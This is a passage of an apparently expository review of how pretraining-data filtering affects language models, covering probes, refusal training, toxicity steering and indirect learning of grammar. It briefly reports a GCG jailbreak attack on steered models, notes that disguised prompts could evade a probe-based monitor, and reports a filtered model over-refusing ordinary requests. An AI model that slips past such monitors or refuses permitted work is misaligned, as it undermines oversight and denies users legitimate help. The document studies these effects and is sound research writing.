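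Near-equal probe scores do not prove that the two models represent medicine equally well. Noise in the labels limits how high any probe can score, so it can hide a real difference between two models near that limit. Rathi and Radford plot the performance of their filtering classifier alongside the probes, but the classifier was trained on four times as many tokens and could use the words on both sides of each token. The probed models process text only from left to right, so they cannot use later words to interpret an ambiguous word.

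The comparison with the twin also doesn't show how much of the score comes from vocabulary. With about two million labelled tokens, a probe can learn directly that "catheter" is medical. Word-count and untrained-network baselines would show how much of the task a probe can learn this way. If both scored nearly as well as the filtered models, the small gap between those models and their twins would be little evidence of what the filter left behind.

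For the within-domain probe, Rathi and Radford took papers from the neurology and infectious-disease sections of medRxiv, a medical preprint server. The models trained with token filtering separated these papers from non-medical text about as well as the twin did, but were much worse at separating neurology papers from infectious-disease papers.

This contrast is the most informative probe result in the paper. The main text describes it as an effect of filtering in general, but the detailed results in the appendix show the deficit only for token filtering. Probes separated the two fields noticeably better in document-filtered models. That makes sense if most of those models' training documents still mentioned medicine somewhere, since stray mentions of strokes and infections would help a model learn which medical words go together.

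The experiment also used only 61-million-parameter models, the smallest in the series. On the topic probe, the deficit of the token-filtered models shrank with size. The within-domain deficit might shrink too, because a larger model could learn more from the evidence that remains in the corpus. The definition of medicine leaves in epidemiology and public health, which are related to infectious disease, and psychology and psychiatry, which are related to neurology. A capable enough model might learn from those subjects that "outbreak" and "memory" belong with different kinds of paper. Repeating the probe at 1.8 billion parameters would test this.

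### Trained and untrained tokens

Rathi and Radford suggest that the topic probe may be separating tokens the model was trained on from tokens it wasn't trained on, rather than detecting medicine. The filtered model was not trained on medical tokens, and that alone could be enough for a probe to pick them out. The unfiltered twin was trained on them, so a probe has to rely on what makes them medical.

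A linear probe could plausibly detect tokens that replacement hid from the model throughout training, because their starting vectors would differ from those of common words. Every token enters the network through its own starting vector, which begins as random numbers and changes as the model trains on text containing that token. No training example would adjust a hidden token's vector. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a model's weights a little at each step, may also push the vector towards zero if the developer applies it to starting vectors. The later layers would also be processing inputs unlike any they processed in training.

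Only a few tokens can be untrained in the literal sense. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits rare words into pieces that also occur elsewhere, so the pieces of an unusual drug name may appear in the filtered training data even if the name does not. Many other medical words, such as "cell" and "virus", also appear in text that the filter keeps. The filter therefore often removes a combination of pieces, or a particular use of a word, while the tokens themselves remain in the data. The idea of an untrained token still works for these cases if "untrained" is treated as a matter of degree.

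The probe's failure to separate neurology from infectious disease doesn't show how it separates medical from non-medical text. It may be detecting unfamiliarity, which wouldn't distinguish the two fields because both are unfamiliar to a model trained with replacement. But the model may instead have a crude idea of medicine and no finer one. Someone who knows about doctors and hospitals only from novels could sort medical papers from legal ones and still be unable to sort neurology from infectious disease.

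Loss masking is a problem for the strict version, in which unfamiliar inputs are the whole explanation. Medical words stay in the input under this method, so training does adjust their starting vectors. If the strict version were right, the probe should work clearly better after replacement than after loss masking. Yet Rathi and Radford describe the topic results for token filtering as similar to the twin's, without distinguishing between the two methods. Loss masking does leave medical words untrained as outputs, because the model never has to predict them. That may also affect the activations, but the effect would have to differ from that of unfamiliar inputs.

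The probe's data is weak evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, in which the probe labels everything unfamiliar as medical. The labelled corpus includes chemistry preprints, physics and mathematics papers from arXiv, old books and an encyclopedia of philosophy, and much of their vocabulary is rare on educational web pages. A probe that relied on unfamiliarity alone would mislabel many of these tokens and be penalised for it during fitting. However, a model may have seen an uncommon chemical name dozens of times and a filtered drug name never, so the probe could still be separating words the model has rarely seen from words it has never seen.

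Two other explanations deserve as much attention. The probe may have memorised a list of medical words from its labels, using the activations only to identify each word. Or the model may have learned some medicine from neighbouring subjects, since biology pages describe organs and microbes, and news stories mention hospitals in passing. This second explanation fits the trend with model size particularly well, because a larger model learns more from the same retained text. The unfamiliarity explanation could also fit the trend if larger models are better at detecting unusual text, but it is less obvious why they would be.

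The best way to tell whether the probe detects medicine or unfamiliarity is to test it on unseen words from another subject. A researcher could collect traditional sailing terms that occur in neither model's training data, put them in ordinary sentences, and run the medical probe on them without retraining it. If the probe detects unfamiliarity, it should label many of these terms medical. The twin's probe is a useful comparison because it was trained on medical words that appeared in the twin's training data, so it should rarely label unfamiliar words medical. If the filtered model's probe flagged 50% of the sailing terms and the twin's flagged 5%, most of the filtered model's apparent recognition of medicine would look like a response to unfamiliar words.

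A more expensive test is to filter two unrelated subjects from the same corpus, for example medicine and law, and then train a probe to tell one from the other. Both are now unfamiliar, as neurology and infectious disease were, but they have quite different neighbours in the remaining text. The three explanations predict different results:

| What the probe relies on | Unseen sailing terms | Medicine against law, both filtered |
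|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity | Often labelled medical | Near chance |
| Memorised medical words | No strong tendency either way | Good on words in the probe's training set, poor on new ones |
| What related subjects taught the model | Mostly labelled non-medical | Well above chance, even on new words |

These explanations may all be partly true, and how much each contributes could change with model size and filter type. The models from Rathi and Radford's delayed loss-masking runs could help test them without new training. A model trained on medical text for the first 40% of the run has already been trained on the vocabulary and has lost much of the benefit of filtering. If the topic probe depends mainly on whether the model was ever trained on a word, delaying the filter should weaken that cue. If the probe depends on medical content, it should do no worse, and perhaps slightly better,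 the later the filter starts.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Rathi and Radford ran the topic probe to find out whether a developer can still control how a model responds to questions about a subject it never learned. Filtering could make this harder, because it isn't obvious how a model could learn to decline medical questions if it cannot distinguish them from other questions.

They fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to answer HealthSearchQA questions with a one-sentence refusal and to respond normally to requests from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They chose Alpaca because its wording resembles that of HealthSearchQA, which makes it harder for a model to distinguish the two sets by phrasing alone, and they removed its medical questions. They tested on held-out questions from both sets and repeated the training with three random seeds.

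The model trained with replacement refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered twin, while the loss-masked model refused them slightly less often than the twin. Neither model refused notably more Alpaca requests. The document-filtered model did worst, refusing ordinary Alpaca requests almost as often as health questions, which would make it nearly useless as an assistant.

Rathi and Radford explain the success of replacement in the same way as the topic probe result. They argue that separating seen from unseen tokens is easy and that refusal training needs nothing more. The order of the results partly fits this explanation. Replacement hides medical words most completely and produced the best refusals, while document filtering leaves many of those words in the corpus and produced the worst. But the twin had seen all of the medical text and still kept its refusals to the right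 subject. For the explanation to hold, document filtering would have to leave a model with too much exposure to medicine for it to stand out as new, but too little for the model to distinguish it as a subject. This is possible, but it is an explanation made to fit the result.

Differences in what the models had learned to do may matter as much as differences in what they could recognise. The twin was trained extensively to continue medical text, and refusal training has to overcome that tendency. The model trained with replacement has no comparable tendency, so it might learn refusal more easily even if both models recognised health questions equally well, as the topic probe suggests they roughly do.

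The document-filtered model illustrates that a probe can decode information from a model without the model using it. A linear probe could separate medical from non-medical tokens in its activations almost as well as in the twin's. Yet fine-tuning on two clearly separated sets of questions did not make the model's refusals follow that distinction. The researchers fitted the probe directly to the distinction, whereas fine-tuning on whole replies taught the model a cruder one.

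The over-refusal also depended on how the model had to refuse. In a second version of the experiment, Rathi and Radford trained the models to answer health questions with a single special refusal token instead of a sentence. The document-filtered model then refused few Alpaca requests, and it refused health questions slightly less often than the twin and the model trained with loss masking. Replacement again produced substantially more refusals than the twin, so replacement's advantage seems more robust than the failure of document filtering. With a special token, developers can also make refusals more or less common without retraining the model, by setting a threshold on the probability it assigns to the token before it replies.

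A developer has good reasons to want a filtered model to recognise the missing subject, and so to welcome a high topic-probe score. The replies about colds and Covid are fluent nonsense, and a person with a health problem might act on them. A model that can't answer such a question ought to say so, which requires its internal states to differ between questions it can and can't answer. The same difference could let a company pass medical questions from approved users to a more capable model. Rathi and Radford propose a similar arrangement, in which the public gets a filtered model and trusted users get a complete one.

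Recognition also helps with monitoring. A user can still paste medical text into a filtered model's prompt, and the model might work out an answer from it. Rathi and Radford expect that an advanced model without the background knowledge would have to reason at length to do this, which would give a separate classifier much more text to examine. A topic probe on the model's own activations could also serve as a monitor, as long as it still worked when users disguised the subject. A probe that relied on unfamiliar words would miss medical questions phrased in everyday language, and it would raise false alarms on any other subject missing from the training data.

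If the probe mainly detects unfamiliarity, this kind of recognition can support only a coarse policy. Rathi and Radford conclude from the within-domain result that filtering does not allow fine-grained control over several forget domains. A hospital that wanted its model to decline questions about infectious disease and pass neurology questions to a specialist would need the model to tell the two apart, and the small models trained with token filtering were bad at this. But their evidence comes from two branches of medicine, which share much of their vocabulary and nearly all of their style. Whether their conclusion holds for subjects as far apart as virology and nuclear engineering depends on what the topic probe detects.

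## Probing models trained on different amounts of toxic text

Developers filtered toxic text out of training data well before they tried to filter out medicine or weapons biology. Toxic text is insulting, threatening, obscene, or hostile to a group of people. Unlike medical text, a hateful sentence can consist entirely of ordinary words. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on varying amounts of toxic text and probed the results. They argue that some toxic text in training makes a model easier to detoxify afterwards, because the model learns to represent toxicity more distinctly.

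### Twelve features in four dimensions

A network usually has more features to represent than its activations have dimensions. (Li and colleagues use "feature" for any property of the input with its own direction in activation space, whether or not it comes from an SAE.) Under the superposition hypothesis, which they take from Elhage and colleagues, the features then have to share directions. Li and colleagues define the *entanglement* of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

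E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Each v is a unit vector, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Entanglement is 0 if a feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. Because of the absolute value, opposite directions also count as entangled, since moving along one means moving backwards along the other.

The toy data comes from three generators that cycle through the same four symbols in different ways. Each produces four distinct sequences, for a total of twelve features. The model is a four-layer transformer whose *residual stream*, the vector that every layer takes in and adds to, has only four numbers. Li and colleagues made one generator's sequences rarer than the others' by varying amounts and trained the model ten times on each mixture.

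A result called the Welch bound limits how well the directions can spread out. Among N directions in M dimensions, the largest absolute cosine is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) = √(8 / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43

No arrangement can therefore bring the entanglement of all twelve features below 0.43. The true minimum is slightly higher, because reaching 0.43 would require every pair of directions to meet at the same angle, and at most six lines in four dimensions can do so. In the trained models, the common features had an average entanglement of about 0.8, far above this minimum. The rare features started higher, but their entanglement fell sharply towards that of the common features as Li and colleagues added more data for them.

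This is likely because training reduces the average loss, and confusing two features adds little to that average when the confusion is rare. Suppose one sequence occurs a hundred times as often as another. If the two share a direction, the model can make the prediction that suits the common one and be wrong about 1% of the time. Giving the rare sequence its own direction would push the directions for common sequences closer together and cause more frequent errors. Once the rare sequence appears often enough, giving it a separate direction lowers the average loss.

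If this carries over to filtered language models, a concept that filtering leaves only traces of should lie close to some unrelated, more common concept. A linear probe might still find it, but pushing the activations along its direction would also affect the more common concept.

### Olmo models with and without 4chan

Li and colleagues then trained language models with the Olmo-1B architecture, which has about a billion parameters. Their clean data was C4, a large collection of filtered web pages, and their toxic data came from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its unrestricted discussions. They held the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan posts in steps of five percentage points, from 0% to 25%, training two models with different random seeds at each step. The models trained only on C4 serve as the filtered models. The comparison is inexact because the other models also trained on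 more text in total, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion.

The probes used 8,960 statements from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset of toxic and harmless text about minority groups, with human ratings as labels. Each probe took as input the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, at the last token of each statement. The models have 24 layers of 16 heads, so there were 384 probes per model. Each probe was trained on four-fifths of the statements and scored on the rest.

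Li and colleagues compared probes on the C4-only model with probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan data. The 4chan model's probes were more accurate on average (p = 0.0002), by about one percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The paper gives no unit for the interval, but it must be percentage points because accuracies expressed as fractions cannot differ by more than 1. If the test treats the heads as its sample, as the description suggests, the small p-value does not show that a newly trained pair of models would differ in the same way.

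The difference is clearer at the upper end of the distribution, where the 4chan model has more heads with high probe accuracy. These heads matter more than the average because a developer who wants to intervene on toxicity would use them.

Li and colleagues also trained new probes on the residual stream, using a different collection of online comments, and took the toxicity direction from the most accurate layer. They then listed the 50 tokens whose output vectors were closest to that direction. By their count, about 6 of these were toxic for the C4-only model and about 11 for the 4chan model. The C4-only list has "hate", "fool" and some ethnic slurs among words such as "WorldCat" and "lava". The 4chan list has "stupid", "worst" and "mock" among words such as "nearby" and "complex". The count depends on what is considered toxic, and most of both lists is noise. Both also contain neutral names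 for groups of people, so the probes may be responding partly to the mention of a group, the sort of correlated feature Kumar and colleagues warn about.

Leaving out 4chan made almost no difference to average probe accuracy, so by that measure toxicity is nearly as decodable from the clean model as from the 4chan model. The clean model's toxicity direction is less distinct, though, judging by the best heads and the neighbouring words. The toy experiment would lead one to expect both results. But Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy model, where they knew how many features there were. The 4chan model's better probes could also mean that toxicity produces a larger change in its activations, with the toxicity direction just as close to its neighbours as in the clean model. There is no word-count or untrained-network baseline to show how much of either model's accuracy came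 from training.

Training on clean data also did not stop the model from producing toxic text. Li and colleagues had the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings chosen to provoke toxic continuations. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater, scored the output from 0 to 100. The C4-only model averaged 41.40 and 31.15 on the two sets, against 49.50 and 46.08 for a model trained with 10% 4chan data. The medical filters, by contrast, had brought exam scores down to about chance. Since the clean model here still often produced toxic text, a successful toxicity probe on it is hardly surprising.

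### Steering and what it costs

Li and colleagues tested whether a more distinct direction makes toxicity easier to suppress. They used *inference-time intervention*, a form of activation steering, to shift the output of 30 selected attention heads away from toxicity along their probe directions while the model generated text. They tried three strengths and measured the damage as the loss on ordinary web text.

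| Model and steering | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only, weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| C4 only, medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| C4 only, strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

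The 4chan model is more toxic than the clean model without steering, but less toxic at every steering strength. Weak steering cuts its ToxiGen score by two-thirds and adds 0.03 to the loss, while the same setting barely reduces the clean model's toxicity. Strong steering nearly eliminates the 4chan model's toxic output but raises its loss substantially, to 3.23. That loss is equivalent to choosing each next token from 25 equally likely options, up from 14 without steering.

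Comparing the models at equal steering strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because the same strength raises its loss more. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model give similar losses (2.85 and 2.88), and at these settings the advantage depends on the test. The 4chan model does far better on ToxiGen, scoring 8.19 against the clean model's 19.82 (lower is better), but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts, at 14.28 against 13.33. One possible reason is that the steering was better suited to ToxiGen, which also supplied the texts for the head probes.

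The losses also fit poorly with the entanglement explanation. If toxicity had a cleaner direction in the 4chan model, steering along it should disturb other abilities less. Yet strong steering raised that model's loss by 0.61 and the clean model's by only 0.28. The same nominal strength may move the activations further in the 4chan model, which would explain the larger effect on both toxicity and loss. Without knowing the size of the shifts, we can't conclude from the table that lower entanglement was the cause.

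Ordinary fine-tuning provides evidence that doesn't depend on a probe direction. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies, one marked as better. After DPO, the model trained only on C4 still scored 38.86 on ToxiGen and 29.67 on RealToxicityPrompts. The model trained with 10% 4chan data scored 27.45 and 13.02, and its loss was only 0.02 higher. This may be the best evidence in the paper that toxic training text makes detoxification easier. But supervised fine-tuning on example replies left the two models within two points of each other on ToxiGen.

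Toxicity under steering fell as the share of 4chan text in the training data rose to 10%, then increased again, though it stayed below that of the steered clean model. Toxicity after DPO followed a similar pattern, starting to rise between 10% and 20%. Li and colleagues call 10% the best amount for models and data of this size, and advise developers to find their own figure by experiment.

The models trained on the most 4chan data were the best at recognising toxicity, but not the easiest to detoxify. When Li and colleagues asked the models to label ToxiGen statements with a yes or a no, accuracy kept improving as the share of 4chan data increased, whereas steering worked best at 10%. The head probes compared only the 0% and 25% models, so they did not test the model that responded best to steering.

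Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, a method that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained on 10% 4chan data. The difference of 15 requests could easily be due to chance.

### Other evidence that exposure helps recognition

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 that excluded documents above different Perspective API toxicity thresholds. They then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text on three labelled datasets, including ToxiGen. The more they filtered, the less toxic text the models generated and the worse the models became at identifying it. An inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents, gave the best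 identification on every dataset.

The strictest filter left only 61% of the corpus, and performance on unrelated questions also fell, so some of the damage may come from having less text. That is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the inverse filter also removed text (8% of the corpus) and identification improved. These results come from fine-tuning, which changes the model's own weights, rather than from probing, but they show that the deficit remained after training on labelled examples of the same task.

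The effect can be small, as it was in Li and colleagues' probes. Books were among the most toxic parts of another corpus, the Pile. When Longpre and colleagues removed them all, identification accuracy fell from 90.8% to 90.3% on ToxiGen and from 84.1% to 82.6% on a harder dataset of adversarially written hate speech.

Longpre and colleagues' description of C4 may also help explain why Li and colleagues' clean model was so toxic. The original C4 drops any document containing a word from a list of obscenities, but it keeps hostile text written in polite words, which is common on the web.

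A weakness of Li and colleagues' design is that 4chan is not only more toxic than C4 but also informal and made up of short posts, qualities that might help a model represent online comments of any kind. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, separated the effect of toxicity from the effects of these qualities. They took an almost finished OLMo 1B model, whose original corpus had been rigorously filtered for toxicity, and continued its training on about 4 billion tokens. Some runs included Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter, while others included only the non-toxic sentences from Reddit. They then trained linear probes on the last layer to recognise toxic comments.

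<br>

Training on the full documents improved the probes, but training on the non-toxic Reddit sentences did not, so exposure to forum language alone was evidently not enough. The improvement took very little toxic text. The sentences the classifier rated as definitely toxic came to about 34 million tokens, less than 1% of the continued training.

Wang and colleagues also tried loss masking, which keeps toxic words in the input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Probes detected toxicity better in these models than in models trained normally on the same documents, and the masked models generated far less toxic text. Masking therefore looks better than deletion for developers who want a model to recognise abuse without producing it. The result also shows that a probe can detect toxicity well in a model that was never trained to write toxic words.

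*Safety Pretraining* (2025) measures behaviour instead, testing how often 1.7-billion-parameter models complied with harmful requests after safety training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics. It reports that restricting the pretraining data to the safest documents raised this rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding unsafe material rewritten in an educational style lowered it to 33.6%, and adding refusals and moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. This suggests that a model can benefit from text about harmful content without reading the original.

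Direct replications of Li and colleagues' experiment are hard to find, even in 2026. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes its findings as consistent with theirs, but it concerns text about misbehaving AI systems. Adding synthetic documents in which an AI behaves well improved its models more than just filtering out discussion of AI misbehaviour did. Many of those documents show the AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so the improvement can't be attributed to the description of bad behaviour alone. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) is closer in method because it uses linear probes to separate safe from unsafe web pages. However, it varies the training curriculum, using rewritten versions of harmful text, and does not compare clean data with rising amounts of raw toxic text.

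### Filtering a property and filtering a subject

Rathi and Radford argue that these findings only appear to conflict with the medical experiments, in which replacing medical words with a placeholder made a model easier to train to refuse medical questions. Their reason is that a model can't recognize toxicity just by separating familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Every word of "people like you should go back where you came from" is familiar, and the sentence is hostile because of how the words combine. A model trained without hostile text has had little chance to learn such combinations.

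On this view, toxicity is a property that text on any subject can have, whereas medicine is a subject with its own vocabulary and facts. The distinction is plausible and resembles O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that filtering works better on precise knowledge than on tendencies, but no experiment has tested it directly. The probe results also don't really show the conflict it is meant to explain. Filtering lowered the performance of the medical topic probes only slightly, and that of the toxicity probes by about a point. The studies differ mainly in how easily developers could control the filtered models afterwards.

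The type of filter could explain that difference equally well. Among the medical models, replacement produced the best refusals and document filtering the worst. C4 was also made by filtering whole documents, and the model trained only on C4 was the harder one to control. To test whether toxicity is really the exception, researchers could replace toxic words or passages with a placeholder and repeat the refusal and steering experiments.

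The distinction is also less clear than it seems. Slurs and obscenities are their own vocabulary, and a filter can make them as rare as drug names. A patient can also describe a heart attack without using any medical terms. If familiarity of words is what matters, filtering should damage a toxicity probe more on politely worded hostility than on slurs, and a medical probe more on everyday descriptions of symptoms than on drug names. Researchers could check this by sorting existing test sets by vocabulary.

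ToxiGen was designed to contain implicit hate speech, so it leans towards the hard kind of toxicity. The one-point gap in Li and colleagues' probes is therefore smaller than we would expect from the explanation. C4 may contain enough implicit hostility to teach a model what it looks like. If so, the C4-only model is a poor test of filtering, and a better test would remove implicit hostility as well as obscenity from the training data.

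The probes are not comparable either. Rathi and Radford trained theirs to classify single tokens, using about two million of them, while Li and colleagues trained theirs to classify whole statements, using about seven thousand. The larger set gives a probe far more opportunity to memorise vocabulary. Settling whether properties and subjects really differ would require filtering both from the same corpus by the same method, training equally large models, and giving their probes equal numbers of labels. Restoring the medical text in steps, as Li and colleagues did with 4chan, could show whether control over medical answers also peaks at an intermediate amount.

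## What models learn about things they were never shown directly

A filtered model can recognise medical words or hostile comments, probably because its remaining training text refers to them. An *indirect mention* relates to a thing without demonstrating or teaching it. A successful topic probe should worry a developer only if indirect mentions can give a model the ability the filter was meant to remove, as well as the concept. In that case, the probe might be the first sign that the filter failed. Researchers have studied this by withholding direct examples from training, mostly of everyday objects and English grammar, where it is fairly clear what a direct example is.

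### Two halves of a model that both know a zebra

A vision-language model joins an image network to a language model through an *adapter*, which turns the image network's activations into vectors the language model can take as input. Developers train the adapter on pictures paired with text. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) removed a few objects from these pairs and tested whether the finished model could still name them.

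They built their small models by connecting an image classifier to GPT-2 through an adapter, and trained only the adapter, on captioned photographs. They withheld zebras, bananas, pizzas, umbrellas and toothbrushes. For a larger test they used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters. Its usual image network has already learned from captions, so they replaced it with one trained only to classify images. They withheld 15 objects, five from each of three models.

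Both halves of each model had already been exposed to these objects separately. The image classifiers had learned to name every withheld object. Their last step is linear, so "zebra" could be decoded from their activations in the same sense as with a linear probe. Gideoni and colleagues asked LLaVA's language model questions such as "What is a horse-like animal with black and white stripes?" after training. They report that it still recognised the objects, but give no score.

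The filter dropped a pair if the text named the object or if CLIP, a network that rates how well pictures match text, scored the picture as too similar to a phrase such as "a photo of a zebra". The second check catches zebras captioned as giraffes. Together the checks removed at most 9% of the data. Gideoni and colleagues then showed each model about 100 pictures of each object.

| Model and task | Objects withheld | Full dataset |
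|---|---|---|
| Small model, writing a caption | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| Small model, choosing among 1,000 descriptions | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| LLaVA, describing the picture | 21.5% | 87.3% |

More powerful adapters raised the first result only slightly, to 2.0% and 2.2%. LLaVA described one zebra as "a black and white striped giraffe", so information about the stripes evidently reached the language model. The language model could answer questions about zebras but did not produce the word "zebra" here.

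Gideoni and colleagues explain the failure by a mismatch between the two networks' representations. Let v_i be the image network's vector for object i and w_i the language model's vector for the same object. A linear map that takes every v_i to the right w_i exists only if every linear relation among the image vectors also holds among the word vectors:

if Σ a_i v_i = 0, then Σ a_i w_i = 0

Many relations between concepts don't carry over between image networks and language models. If the vector for "zebra" were the sum of those for "horse" and "stripes" in both, an adapter that had learned horses and stripes could handle zebras without being trained on them. On analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", the text networks tested put the right answer among their ten best guesses more than 75% of the time. Image networks given pictures of the same concepts did so less than 45%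 of the time. As the theory predicted, the models failed on withheld objects, but an adapter might also fail simply because its training didn't cover those objects. Repeating the test with image networks that match the language model more closely would help to separate the two explanations.

LLaVA's higher score may come partly from leakage. An early filter searched for "toothbrush" but missed "tooth brush", and with the roughly 20 pairs this let through, the model detected toothbrushes much more often. After Gideoni and colleagues fixed this, a stricter image filter still cut accuracy on the withheld objects to about half. They also considered whether LLaVA was guessing from the scene, since a description of a bathroom will often mention a toothbrush whether or not there is one. When they asked for only the main object in the picture, accuracy was 19.6%, so such guessing explains little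 of the score.

This experiment withheld less than a data filter does, because both halves of the model had learned about zebras directly and lacked only the link between them. It shows that a concept can be decodable in one part of a system and learned by another, while the system still can't do a task that needs both parts. The toothbrush result may matter more to developers who filter data, because when a model already has the concept, about 20 examples that the filter misses can supply much of the missing ability.

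Colour is an older case of a concept learned from mentions alone. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou and colleagues compared how text-trained language models arrange colour words with how people perceive the colours. The two arrangements matched better than chance, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. The models had picked up some of the relations between colours from the way people write. Gideoni and colleagues compared how similar different networks rate the same pairs of captioned photographs. The disagreement between an image network and a text network was 3.3 times as large as that between two text networks, which suggests that text alone gives incomplete knowledge of whole scenes.

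### Rules learned without examples

Grammar provides better evidence that a model can gain an ability from indirect mentions. For *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize* (2024), Patil, Jumelet and colleagues deleted one grammatical construction at a time from a corpus, trained models on what was left, and tested whether the models could still judge the deleted construction. Jumelet's doctoral thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), describes the method in detail.

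The corpus contained about 3 million sentences from English Wikipedia. A parser labelled the grammatical structure of each sentence, and 15 filters used these labels to find and delete the target constructions. Patil and colleagues cut the filtered and unfiltered corpora to the same number of sentences. On each corpus they trained five transformers and five LSTMs, an older kind of network, all with about 67 million parameters. They tested the models on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

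One pair is "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear". The verb has to agree with "sketch", although "lights" is closer to it. The filter for this construction deleted every sentence whose subject contains a phrase like "of lights", which came to 18.5% of the corpus. The remaining text still had such phrases in other positions, as in "she drew a sketch of lights", and it still had verbs agreeing with simpler subjects. A model that learned both patterns could combine them. The effect of the filter is

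accΔ = accuracy of the filtered model − average accuracy of the models trained on the full corpus

Patil and colleagues found that both kinds of network did surprisingly well. In a later study of the same constructions, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the effects of the deletions as generally modest.

A small accΔ can mean either that the model learned the construction indirectly or that models don't learn it even from the full corpus. The filter for questions such as "Should I ever join?" deleted 0.01% of the sentences, or roughly 300. Dai and colleagues trained five new models on the full corpus with the same recipe, and they got only 31% of such pairs right. The "sketch of lights" case is stronger evidence of indirect learning, since the filter deleted nearly a fifth of the sentences and models trained on the full corpus get about 90% of these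 pairs right.

The filters also differ in how much the model has to generalize. Some delete every instance of a construction, while others delete only those containing words from the test. The filter for passives removes only passive sentences with verbs that BLiMP uses, so a model can learn the passive directly and then has to extend it to just a few more verbs. A comparable medical filter would delete text about the side effects of one drug but keep such text for every other drug.

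Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, used a harder set of rules. Linguists have long argued that children hear too few examples to learn certain rules from experience, and so must be born with some knowledge of grammar. Yang and colleagues chose four rules that feature in this debate:

- *Question formation*: "Will the man who did read the book leave?" is fine, but "Did the man who read the book will leave?" is not.
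- *Islands*: some parts of a sentence block questions about what is inside them, so nobody says "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- *Binding*: in "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word can't be "himself".
- *Wanna*: "Who do you want to laugh?" doesn't shorten to "Who do you wanna laugh?"

They built corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of five, mainly from transcribed speech, film subtitles and simple written stories. From one version they deleted all the direct evidence they could identify for the four rules. In the other they put direct examples back at their natural rate, which was about 0.2% of sentences for question formation and 0.07% for binding. These are the transformers' scores, averaged over three training runs, with chance at 50%:

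| Rule | 10M words, no direct examples | 10M words, with direct examples | 50M words, no direct examples | 50M words, with direct examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2% | 67.9% | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| Question formation | 55.7% | 55.0% | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 53.4% | 65.1% | 62.1% |
| Wanna | 77.7% | 64.9% | 84.9% | 75.2% |

The transformers trained without direct examples beat chance on all four rules after only 10 million words. Putting the examples back had no consistent effect. The models trained without the examples did better on *wanna*, perhaps because deleting many ordinary questions raised the share of the remaining questions that contain the word. That advantage may have little to do with grammar. Yang and colleagues suggest that a rare form's prominence may matter more than the amount of related text.

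The measured abilities were also weak. One model was right on only 55.7% of pairs, and question formation stayed close to chance even at 100 million words with the direct examples left in. The direct examples may have made so little difference because they were so rare. Developers are usually interested in the opposite case, where the unfiltered data contains many direct examples and the model trained on it has clearly learned from them.

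### Which sentences teach a rule

If models learn a rule without direct examples, other sentences must be teaching it. Dai and colleagues looked for them with *influence functions*, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training sentence were missing, without retraining it. They first need a smooth measure of how well the model handles a construction. For one BLiMP pair, let m be the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. The penalty −log σ(m), where σ is the sigmoid function, is small when the model clearly prefers the grammatical sentence. Averaging this penalty over many pairs gives f. The effect on f of removing sentence i from N training sentences is approximately

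(1/N) · qᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

Here g_i is the gradient of the model's loss on sentence i, which measures how that loss responds to small changes in the weights. The vector q is the gradient of f, and H is a matrix describing how the training loss curves around the final weights. A sentence scores highly if learning to predict it moves the weights in a direction that also improves the model's grammar. H is too large to compute for any sizeable network, so Dai and colleagues used an approximation. They also scaled the scores to stop sentences with unusually large gradients from dominating the ranking.

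Patil and colleagues ranked all 2.4 million training sentences for each of their 15 constructions and examined the top 60,000. Direct examples were overrepresented among these but still a minority. They made up 34.1% of the top sentences for the sketch-of-lights construction and less than 19% for each of the others. The median was 5.7%.

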